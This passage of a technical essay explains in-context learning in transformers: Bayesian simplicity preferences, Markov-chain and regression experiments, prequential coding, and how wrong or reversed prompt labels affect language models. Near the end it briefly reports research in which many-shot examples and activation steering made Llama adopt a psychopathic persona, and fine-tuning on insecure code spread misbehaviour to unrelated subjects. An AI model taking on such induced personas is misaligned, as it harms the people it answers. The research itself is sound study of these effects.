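The unknown bias, with its best θ, always fits at least as well as the fair coin, so a learner that compared only best fits would never favour the fair coin. Averaging over θ changes this because most values of θ predict a balanced sequence badly. At θ = 0.9, for example, a given sequence with five heads in ten tosses has a probability of about 1 in 169,000. The penalty grows with the number of tosses, and 50 heads in 100 tosses favour the fair coin by about 8 to 1.

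These odds assume that both kinds of coin are equally common. If only one training task in ten used a fair coin, five heads in ten tosses would favour the unknown bias by 3.3 to 1. The predictor can also combine the two hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. If both kinds of coin are equally common, then after eight heads in ten tosses it gives the next toss a 67 per cent chance of heads, between the 50 per cent for a fair coin and the 75 per cent for an unknown bias.

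Real language models behave partly like this. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts containing the results of biased coin flips. The models often started from a wrong prior, but with enough flips they updated broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The flips also affected their predictions more than explicit instructions about the bias did. These results are evidence that models can update in a Bayesian way, but they don't test whether models prefer simple hypotheses.

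### Two orders of Markov chain

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers trained on tasks where a flexible hypothesis can always reproduce a simple one. The main tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. In an order-1 chain it depends on the last symbol, and in an order-3 chain on the last three. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 3 × 2 = 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 27 × 2 = 54. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference.

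Half of the training sequences came from each order, and each sequence had its own randomly drawn chain, so the transformer had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. After training, Deora and colleagues gave it 300 symbols from a new chain and compared its prediction with bigram statistics, which record how often each symbol followed the current one, and tetragram statistics, which record how often each symbol followed the last three.

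The transformer's predictions matched the tetragram statistics on order-3 prompts and the bigram statistics on order-1 prompts, even though tetragram statistics can also describe an order-1 chain. The two statistics differ most in short prompts, where most three-symbol histories have occurred only a few times, and there the predictions were clearly closer to the bigram statistics. A second transformer, trained on orders 1 and 2, matched the trigram statistics on order-2 prompts and the bigram statistics on order-1 prompts.

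The coin calculation carries over. For V symbols and a long prompt of length T, the log-probability of the prompt X under order s is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (best fit at order s) − (Vˢ(V − 1)/2) log T.

The penalty is 3 log T for order 1 and 27 log T for order 3. If the true chain has order 1, both orders fit almost equally well, so the smaller penalty favors order 1. If the true chain has order 3, the advantage in fit of order 3 grows by a roughly constant amount per symbol and eventually exceeds its extra penalty of 24 log T. In a prompt of 300 symbols, each of the 27 three-symbol histories occurs only about 11 times, so the formula is a rough guide to the experiment.

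### The same choice in regression and grammar

In the regression version, each prompt contained inputs and noise-free labels, and the true rule used either all the input features or only the first half. With 20 features and 15 examples, infinitely many 20-weight rules fit any set of labels exactly, but a ten-weight rule almost never fits labels generated by a random 20-weight rule. An exact fit by a ten-weight rule is therefore very strong evidence for that rule, and in such cases the transformer's predictions were much closer to the ten-weight solution.

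Gradient descent starting from zero weights on the same 15 examples would reach the smallest-norm solution, which spreads weight over all 20 features. The transformer's preference within a prompt therefore differs from gradient descent's implicit bias in linear regression.

The grammar version used short strings of a's and b's. In the test prompts, the simple grammar produced only "ab" and "ba", while the complex one could also produce "aa" and "bb". If every string so far has been "ab" or "ba", both grammars are possible, but the complex one would probably have produced "aa" or "bb" by now. If the probabilities are drawn uniformly, the odds in favour of the simple grammar are 5 to 1 after three such strings and 57 to 1 after 16, which is about how many fit in the training length of 50 symbols. The transformer identified the grammar at that length but was less accurate in very short prompts.

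### Removing the simple tasks from training

Deora and colleagues tested whether these results reflect a general bias toward simplicity in transformers by training one only on order-3 chains. The model used order-3 statistics even on order-1 prompts. Models trained only on order-2 chains, or only on regression tasks that used every feature, also applied the more complex solution to simpler prompts. The architecture and training method were unchanged, so the earlier bias toward the simpler order must have come from the training mixture.

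A Bayesian predictor would behave in the same way. If order 1 never occurs as a separate class in training, the predictor assigns it zero prior probability and treats an order-1 prompt as an unusual order-3 sequence. Averaging over parameters penalises a flexible hypothesis only relative to a simpler one that also has nonzero prior probability.

Chains of untrained orders gave a similar result. A transformer trained on orders 1 and 3 was given order-2 prompts, for which trigram statistics are the simplest sufficient description. Its predictions did not follow the bigram statistics, but they were about equally close to the trigram and tetragram ones. The relative gap between the best and second-best match was 0.11, compared with 1.62 on order-1 prompts and 1.07 on order-3 prompts. On order-4 prompts, the model used tetragram statistics. It had learned to choose between the two classes it was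 trained on, and showed no sign of a general preference for the simplest sufficient rule.

The other ablations show what made the choice easier or harder to learn:

- When order-1 chains made up only a tenth of the training data, the transformer still learned to use bigram statistics on them. As their share rose, tetragram statistics became harder to learn, though larger batches helped.
- A transformer with an embedding size of 30 learned the bigram statistics but not the tetragram ones. Larger models learned both, and sooner.
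- LSTMs needed much more capacity than transformers to choose the right order consistently.

Architecture therefore affects whether a network can learn to choose between the two rules, and a small network may give simple answers only because it never learned the complex rule. These experiments don't include a training mixture in which prompts that fit both rules usually continue according to the complex one. If the preference for the simple rule comes from a learned prior, training on such a mixture should reverse it, though a strong built-in bias would work against the reversal.

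### Next-token loss as a code length

The training objective also helps explain why models learn such priors. Elmoznino and colleagues start from prequential coding, a method of compressing data with a learning algorithm. A sender and a receiver share the algorithm, but only the sender has the data. The sender encodes the first item using the predictions of an untrained model. Both then train the model on that item and use the updated model to encode or decode the next one, and so on. The receiver can repeat every training step, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the model's parameters.

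An item with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the whole dataset takes

L = Σᵢ −log₂ p(dᵢ₊₁ | d₁, …, dᵢ).

For the coin with unknown bias, the best prediction after h heads in n tosses is a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) for heads. The first toss takes 1 bit to encode. If it is heads, a second head has probability 2/3 and takes 0.58 bits. All ten tosses together take 11.44 bits with five heads and 8.95 bits with eight, while the fair coin always takes 10. The differences of 1.44 and 1.05 bits are the base-2 logarithms of the odds of 2.7 and 2.1. A code built from successive predictions therefore penalizes flexibility by the same amount as averaging over θ.

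A language model's loss on a sequence is this sum, apart from the base of the logarithm. The earlier part of the sequence acts as the training data, and the model's internal activations act as the fitted parameters. Minimising the loss over many sequences favours weights that predict well after only a few examples. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that this training jointly minimises the error on the examples and the complexity of the rule inferred from them.

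One experiment tested whether the usual training objective pushes models toward simple rules by comparing two sets of models that differed only in their objective. One set learned to predict the label of a new input, as usual. The control set learned to predict the label of an input that had already appeared in the context, with a narrow bottleneck to prevent the models from looking the label up. Both sets did equally well on new inputs when contexts were long, but the usual objective gave better predictions when they were short, especially on harder tasks. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line, the control models fitted high-order polynomial curves, while the usual models stayed closer to the line. Training only on the later half of each sequence also weakened the pressure toward simple rules, since most of that pressure comes from predictions made with little data.

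A short code on the training tasks does not guarantee a short code on a new one, as Deora and colleagues' order-3 model illustrates. If all the training sequences come from order-3 chains, the loss never rewards a separate order-1 rule. Even on familiar tasks, a network may not find the best code. In the game Mastermind, where a player infers a secret code from partial feedback on guesses, ordinary networks trained by SGD on each new game did better than in-context learners when given enough examples. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because a single pass through a transformer does limited computation, whereas SGD can run for more steps.

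### A simple strategy can use a flexible hypothesis

The variety of training tasks also changes the method a model uses in context. Suppose a model trains on draws from two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and one with 10 per cent, and a prompt then shows seven red balls in ten draws. One strategy is to identify the urn, which is almost certainly the first, and predict red with probability 0.9. Another is to ignore the known urns and estimate the proportion from the draws alone, which gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 0.67. The first strategy is better on the two training urns, and the second is better on new ones.

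Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied transformers on tasks of this kind, along with regression and classification. With few training tasks, the transformers identified the task from memory. With many, they used the general method. At intermediate numbers they generalised first and switched to memory later. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance by

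log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the advantage of memorising in training loss, and ΔC is its extra complexity. They estimated complexity from the compressed size of the code and data that each strategy needs. A list of urns gets longer with every urn, while the general method stays short. Early in training the complexity term dominates, and later the loss term can overtake it. After fitting three constants in each setting, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely, including in training conditions that they had not used for the fit. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more.

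This bias toward simple strategies stored in the weights can conflict with a preference for simple explanations of the examples in a prompt. The general urn method is the shorter program, but its hypothesis is more flexible than a choice between two known urns because it allows any proportion of red balls. Similarly, a transformer trained only on order-3 chains needs just one counting method, but it applies a 54-parameter hypothesis to data that need only six parameters.

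Factors other than complexity also influence which strategy a model learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on fixed sets of Markov chains with ten states. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned to recognise which chain they were seeing, while those trained on more learned to count bigrams, which also works on new chains. With between about 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the networks eventually switched from counting bigrams to memorisation, although the 7,000 figure is extrapolated from the time the switch took.

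Gibson and colleagues then slowed the learning of the general method by rescaling one gradient, without altering the network or the data. This roughly doubled the lower threshold. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain, the threshold rose tenfold. The boundary therefore depends on which mechanism forms first. Wurgaft and colleagues' fitted constants could be adjusted to fit these differences in speed, but a fixed measure of complexity could not predict them.

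Two theoretical studies of simpler models find benefits from diverse training tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss fell with both 10 and 100 training tasks, but loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 and fell steadily with 100. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measure diversity by how little the tasks overlap in the directions they use, instead of by the number of tasks. More of this diversity shortens the early plateau in training and explains why models appear to generalise beyond their training tasks. A thousand variations on one kind of task may therefore teach a model less than a thousand tasks that differ more.

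### Tests on large language models

Ordinary text has a less precisely controlled mixture of tasks than these experiments, so researchers need to test the preferences of large language models directly. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted two rules, copying the first bit or taking the majority of three chosen bits. If those are the second, fourth and fifth bits, both rules give 1 for 11010. For 10110, the first bit gives 1 and the majority gives 0. When the two rules disagreed on the final query, GPT-4 followed the first-bit rule. When the labels in the prompt contradicted the first bit, its answers agreed more with the majority rule.

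The test used 50 prompts and one pair of function types. The first bit is also the most prominent position in the string, so GPT-4 may have favoured the rule because of the bit's position rather than the rule's simplicity. Copying a middle bit would be a better comparison. In the prompts for the second result, every label was the opposite of the first bit, and so was the majority answer to the query. GPT-4 could therefore have matched the majority rule by reversing the first bit, without computing a majority.

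Elmoznino and colleagues found that GPT-4 did far worse on Mastermind than small transformers trained on the game, and also worse than a baseline that predicts each label in proportion to its frequency in the prompt. The score was cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but the result still shows that broad pretraining does not always produce a good prior for an unfamiliar task.

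In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models a description of a fictional tree of categories with some facts missing, and asked them to state hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. If rats and squirrels are both rodents, the single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" can replace separate ones about rats and squirrels. Sun and Saparov scored each valid set of hypotheses by the average number of times each hypothesis was used to explain the observations, divided by the same average for the simplest set. In one example, the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times. A valid set of five hypotheses used ten times in total averages two uses per hypothesis, so it scores 2/3.

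The models often explained every observation without finding the simplest set of hypotheses. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B, but even they found the simplest set less often than they explained the observations, and their success at finding it declined faster as the trees grew. Some failures are probably reasoning errors, since models also reversed relations, as in "all mammals are cats". Others, such as repeating the observations as hypotheses, look more like a missing preference for simplicity. Eight worked examples from trees of the same height helped models find simpler hypotheses in the larger trees, but eight from the smallest trees did not help significantly.

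## Wrong labels in a prompt compared with wrong labels in training

When some of the labels in a prompt are wrong, a language model can still answer correctly in two ways. It can infer the rule from the other examples, much as a network trained on noisy labels does, or it can ignore the labels and rely on what it learned in pretraining. A network trained from random weights can only do the first. High accuracy despite wrong labels is therefore weaker evidence that a model learned from the examples when they are in a prompt than when they are in the training data.

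### Early experiments with random and reversed labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones. It tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels generally lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct labels. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models usually still did better with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

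Other changes to the examples often did more harm. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are available and what format to use.

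When every label in the prompt was wrong, the classification score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fell by nearly 10 points but stayed well above its score without examples. Averaging labels that are all wrong can't produce the right answer, so GPT-J must have learned it in pretraining. These results therefore don't show that the models learned a correct rule from noisy labels.

Larger models sometimes followed the wrong labels in a prompt. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to 100 per cent, the accuracy of small models changed little, but that of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored about 10 per cent.

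Factors other than model size also mattered. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell to about chance but no lower, even though the largest has 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31 per cent with all labels reversed, but versions fine-tuned to follow instructions stayed at chance or above. This fine-tuning also made the models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". It therefore seems to have improved learning from examples but made it harder for examples to override the usual meanings of words.

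### Where false examples take effect in the network

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how false labels in a prompt change a model's internal predictions. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, using prompts in which every example of a class had the same wrong label. They applied each model's output layer to its intermediate layers to see what it would predict partway through. Du and colleagues later used the same method on memorised additions.

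In GPT-J, accuracy was similar for prompts with correct and false labels up to layer 13, then diverged. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with false labels from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5 to 64.0 per cent. In two other models, the same kind of change raised accuracy with false labels by only 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points.

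Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. Some heads in the later layers copied false labels from similar examples. Removing five of them reduced the gap between correct and false prompts by an average of 38.9 per cent.

In these experiments, using random labels instead of correct ones in a prompt with 40 examples lowered GPT-J's performance by 15 points, while consistently wrong labels lowered it by 28. As in training, consistent errors did more damage than random ones. Min and colleagues used fewer examples and scored the answers differently, so the drop they found with random labels isn't directly comparable to the 15-point drop here.

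### Noisy prompts in 2024

In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) used prompts with ten examples and varied the noise rate from zero to 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage accuracy at those two noise rates when they chose examples similar to the query.

| Model | Detecting paraphrases | Rating film reviews (five classes) | Detecting hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
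| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 70.3 → 52.5 | 35.6 → 26.4 | 65.7 → 50.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 70.3 → 60.0 | 49.8 → 40.4 | 71.4 → 55.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 72.3 → 62.3 | 47.7 → 39.2 | 74.6 → 57.5 |

In the two-class tasks, 50 per cent noise makes the labels random. With five classes, the correct label is still four times as common as any one wrong label, so a network with thousands of training labels could average out the errors. A prompt with ten examples has only about two labels per class if the classes are equally common, which is too few for the errors to cancel reliably.

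Kang and colleagues first corrected all ten labels together, using a separate model fine-tuned on a small clean dataset. At 50 per cent noise, this raised GPT-Neo's accuracy on paraphrases from 52.5 to 67.4 per cent.

*Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) removed the influence of word meanings by training small transformers on linear regression with 20 input features. The transformers tolerated moderate random noise in the examples. With about 20 examples, least squares made large errors while the transformer kept improving. With that many examples, least squares has just enough parameters to fit every noisy label, as in the double descent experiments.

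The transformers did worse than simple baselines when the noise was proportional to the label or consisted of occasional extreme values. Training them on noisy examples made them more robust to high noise. This suggests that their tolerance of noise depended partly on pretraining. Deora and colleagues found that the choice between simple and complex rules also depended partly on pretraining.

### How many examples it takes to change a label's meaning

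An idealised calculation shows why random and reversed labels can have such different effects. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two hypotheses: "positive" and "negative" have their usual meanings, or someone has swapped them. Pretraining makes the first hypothesis 99 times as probable as the second. Each hypothesis also includes an error rate of one label in ten.

A label that contradicts the usual meaning then has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second, so it divides the odds by 9. A label that agrees with the usual meaning multiplies them by 9. After a agreeing and c contradicting examples, the odds in favour of the usual meanings are

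99 × 9^(a − c).

If contradicting examples outnumber agreeing ones by two, the odds still favor the usual meanings by 1.2 to 1. If the margin is three, the odds favor the swapped meanings by 7.4 to 1. With eight contradicting examples and no agreeing ones, they favor the swapped meanings by about 435,000 to 1.

Random labels mostly offset each other, because about half agree with the usual meaning, but the balance isn't exact. In a prompt with 16 random labels, those that contradict the usual meaning outnumber those that agree by three or more about 23 per cent of the time. With 40 labels, this rises to about 32 per cent, because the typical imbalance grows with the square root of the number of examples while the prior odds stay the same. Adding more random labels therefore makes this idealised model less reliable.

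For a model that is 90 per cent accurate when it uses the usual meanings, the 16-label figure implies an average accuracy of about 72 per cent. This loss is much larger than the one Min and colleagues found. Higher prior odds or weaker evidence from each example would reduce the loss.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of this calculation to real models. The log-odds of a target behaviour after N supporting examples are

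b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log of the prior odds and γ is the strength of the evidence. If α is zero, every example counts equally, as in the calculation above. If α is positive, each additional example counts for less. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when N exceeds (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Diminishing evidence increases the number of examples needed by more when the prior against the behaviour is stronger. With prior odds of 99 to 1 against the behaviour and γ = ln 9, setting α to 0.5 increases the number from three to five. With prior odds of 9,999 to 1 and the same γ, it increases the number from five to 18.

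Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, answering yes-or-no questions. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. Adding a vector for the persona to the model's internal activations reduced the number of examples it needed to adopt the persona, as a change in b would. The results were similar for financial news with permuted sentiment labels.

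All the examples in each prompt supported the same behaviour, and the researchers fitted averages over many prompts. The experiment therefore tests how agreeing evidence accumulates, but not whether conflicting labels cancel each other out.

### Newer tests that depart from the calculation

Eight reversed examples often have less effect than the calculation predicts. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4 per cent of film reviews correctly with no examples and 92.5 per cent with eight correct ones. With eight reversed examples it scored 47.4 per cent. If it had fully reversed its answers, it would have scored below 10 per cent.

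When the examples for news topics consistently used the wrong topic for each class, the model partly stopped using the correct labels but did not properly learn the new ones. It gave the correct topic 43.9 per cent of the time, the topic implied by the examples 20.8 per cent and another topic the remaining 35 per cent.

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't reverse label meanings from a few examples. But accuracy on sentiment was still falling as the number of examples rose from one to eight, so the model may have been partway to reversing them. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested improved at a task with flipped labels when given examples. These included state-space models, which carry a running memory through the text instead of attending back to earlier words. Both results can hold, because a model can improve at the task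 without completely reversing the labels.

A single wrong example can also have far more effect than it should. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks that models can't solve from prior knowledge. In one, the prompt uses an unknown operator, as in "2 ? 3 = 5", and the model has to work out that it means addition. The researchers then changed one example to follow a different operator, such as multiplication.

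Across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. In the idealised calculation with equal prior odds, seven correct examples and one wrong one give odds of 9⁶ to 1 (about 531,000 to 1) for the correct rule. Even a model that chose operators in proportion to their frequency in the examples would choose the wrong one only one time in eight.

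When a wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed the wrong operator 81 per cent of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, so the models were not simply guessing. A single wrong example in a prompt can therefore act as a competing rule, whereas in training many other examples usually outweigh it.

The position of a wrong example sometimes matters too. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), wrong examples near the end of the prompt did more harm than earlier ones. But *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that ten noisy examples among 39 in the prompt seriously impaired function fitting wherever they appeared. The idealised calculation does not account for order.

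A third problem is that two hypotheses may not be enough. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) confirmed that random labels do little harm, but found that examples with identical labels are very damaging. After eight examples labelled "cat", six models with up to 8 billion parameters classified at most 12 per cent of dog descriptions correctly. Qwen3-8B scored 42 per cent when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were.

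"Always answer cat" is also a simple rule that fits such a prompt. If half of the eight inputs described dogs and each label had a one in ten chance of being wrong, the labels would be 9⁴ = 6,561 times as likely under this rule as under the usual meanings. A Bayesian predictor that includes constant answers among its hypotheses could therefore show the same collapse.

Liu also used nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". Four models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on the labels shown and less than 0.2 per cent on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with Bayesian accounts in which the model infers a hidden concept from the prompt. But a Bayesian predictor could infer that answers come only from the labels it has seen, so the result mainly rules out accounts without this hypothesis.

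These tests by Krishna Kumar, Jiao and Liu used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Reporting only average results for large models can also be misleading. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and found that GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 per cent. Many individual answers changed, but gains on some questions offset losses on others. Wrong labels differ from irrelevant text, but the same offsetting could hide their effects.

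### Gradient descent inside a prompt

If language models learned from prompts by gradient descent, many results about training might carry over. Von Oswald and colleagues are among those who showed that transformers can implement gradient descent on examples in a prompt. The simplest case starts with a linear model whose weights are zero. One gradient step on squared error changes the weights to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the score for a new input x becomes

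(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the examples and their labels, N is the number of examples, and η is the step size. An attention layer can compute the same sum by comparing the new input with each example and adding up the labels, each weighted by how closely its example matches the input.

*Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (Frei and Vardi, 2024) analyses a transformer of this kind on data with two classes, whose inputs form clouds around μ and −μ. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong, the average of yᵢxᵢ is (1 − 2p)μ, apart from random variation. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the average points in the same direction as with clean labels but is 60 per cent as long.

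The earlier sections described this same cancellation for training. Frei and Vardi proved that the transformer can classify new inputs well at any fixed noise rate below one half, if the signal is strong enough and there are enough examples and pretraining tasks. The pretraining tasks did not have to include label noise.

They also showed that the transformer can memorise wrong labels without losing accuracy on new inputs. For example, suppose the comparison weights are simple, the inputs have 10,000 dimensions with random variation of size 1 in each, μ has length 10, and 20 of 100 labels are wrong. If the query repeats a mislabelled example, that example's match with itself contributes about 10,100 toward the wrong label. The other 99 examples, 80 correctly labelled and 19 mislabelled, contribute about 6,100 toward the correct label, so the transformer usually repeats the error.

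A new input is not among the examples, so it has no such match with itself. The examples contribute about 6,000 toward its correct class, while random variation is typically around 1,200, so the transformer classifies it correctly in nearly all cases. This is benign overfitting, and it depends on having many more dimensions than examples, as in linear regression.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tested the effect in simulations. Transformers could memorise prompts in which 40 per cent of the labels were flipped and still classify clean queries well. In high dimensions, adding noise to the query labels used in training sometimes reduced accuracy on new queries to about 50 per cent, even though the model fitted 75 per cent of the labels in the prompt.

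The restrictions limit what these results imply for language models. Frei and Vardi's attention layer leaves out the softmax, the step that turns match scores into proportions. Each example is a single vector instead of a passage of text, and the transformer trains only on tasks from one family. The calculation also performs only one gradient step, so it has no later stage in which wrong labels gradually gain influence. A transformer can implement gradient descent in this setting, but that doesn't establish that a language model does so with ordinary prompts.

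### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same errors

Direct comparisons suggest that training can be better than prompting both at learning a reversed rule and at withstanding random errors. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When the researchers swapped the "yes" and "no" labels, prompting alone did very badly. Fine-tuning worked significantly better, especially when combined with examples in the prompt.

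*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) compared ordinary prompting with a method that uses gradient descent to adjust the model's internal representation of the examples. That method did better on two benchmarks with up to 75 per cent of the labels corrupted. On questions with four options, however, 75 per cent corruption makes each option equally likely to appear as the label. Any success at that level must come from pretraining or the format of the examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate error cancellation.

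Models can generalise differently from a prompt than from training, even when the information is correct. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) cites earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". It also cites a study by Chan and colleagues, which found that models generalise differently from information in the context than from information in the weights. A student's ability to apply a rule after fine-tuning therefore does not reliably predict what it would infer from the same sentences in a prompt.

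Harmful behaviour needs a separate test for the same reason. Bigelow and colleagues found that enough examples of a harmful persona made Llama answer further questions as that persona would, but the test questions concerned the same persona as the examples, whereas in the fine-tuning experiments of Betley and colleagues, misbehaviour spread from insecure code to unrelated subjects.

### Which training mechanisms have a counterpart

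The evidence for error cancellation is strongest in small transformers. Language models also have to group examples that belong together, and Jiao and colleagues show that one wrong example may influence a model far too much.

The order of learning is harder to compare. In training, a network often learns shared patterns before it memorises wrong labels. Halawi and colleagues found a similar sequence across layers instead of training steps, with accurate predictions in the middle layers and copied errors near the end. Liu found that Llama-3.2-1B had the correct answer in nearly all cases at layers 9 to 11, but in none at layer 14 when every example had the same label. With balanced labels, accuracy still fell to 49 per cent, so misleading labels don't explain the whole decline.

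The correct answers in these middle layers may also have come from pretraining. Jiao and colleagues' operator task avoids this problem because the model has to get the rule from the prompt. Information about the correct and the wrong rule appeared together in the early and middle layers, and the model became confident only in the late ones. At the end, when asked to name the rule, it gave the correct one a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. These results count against the idea that correct rules generally come first within a prompt.

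Later layers sometimes do more than copy wrong labels from the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition examples in which every answer is one too high. The models first worked out the ordinary sum, then applied the extra step they had inferred from the examples. The error was added to a correct computation, as with memorised labels in training.

SGD noise has no direct counterpart when a model reads a prompt, because the weights don't undergo repeated random updates. A transformer might still prefer sparse solutions. Frei and Vardi cite work by Bai and colleagues showing that transformers can implement the Lasso, which favours sparse solutions. But this preference would come from an algorithm stored in the weights rather than from noise.

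| Mechanism in training | Counterpart in a prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation of random errors | Shown in simplified transformers, unreliable in language models | Frei and Vardi proved it for a linear attention layer, but Jiao and colleagues found large losses from one wrong example |
| Shared patterns before wrong labels | Plausible across layers, not established | Halawi and colleagues found correct predictions before copied errors, but both rules appeared together in the operator task |
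| Prior toward simple functions | Shown in small transformers whose pretraining included simple tasks | Deora and colleagues found that the preference disappeared when they removed those tasks |
| Noise from SGD | Absent | The weights stay fixed while the model reads the prompt |
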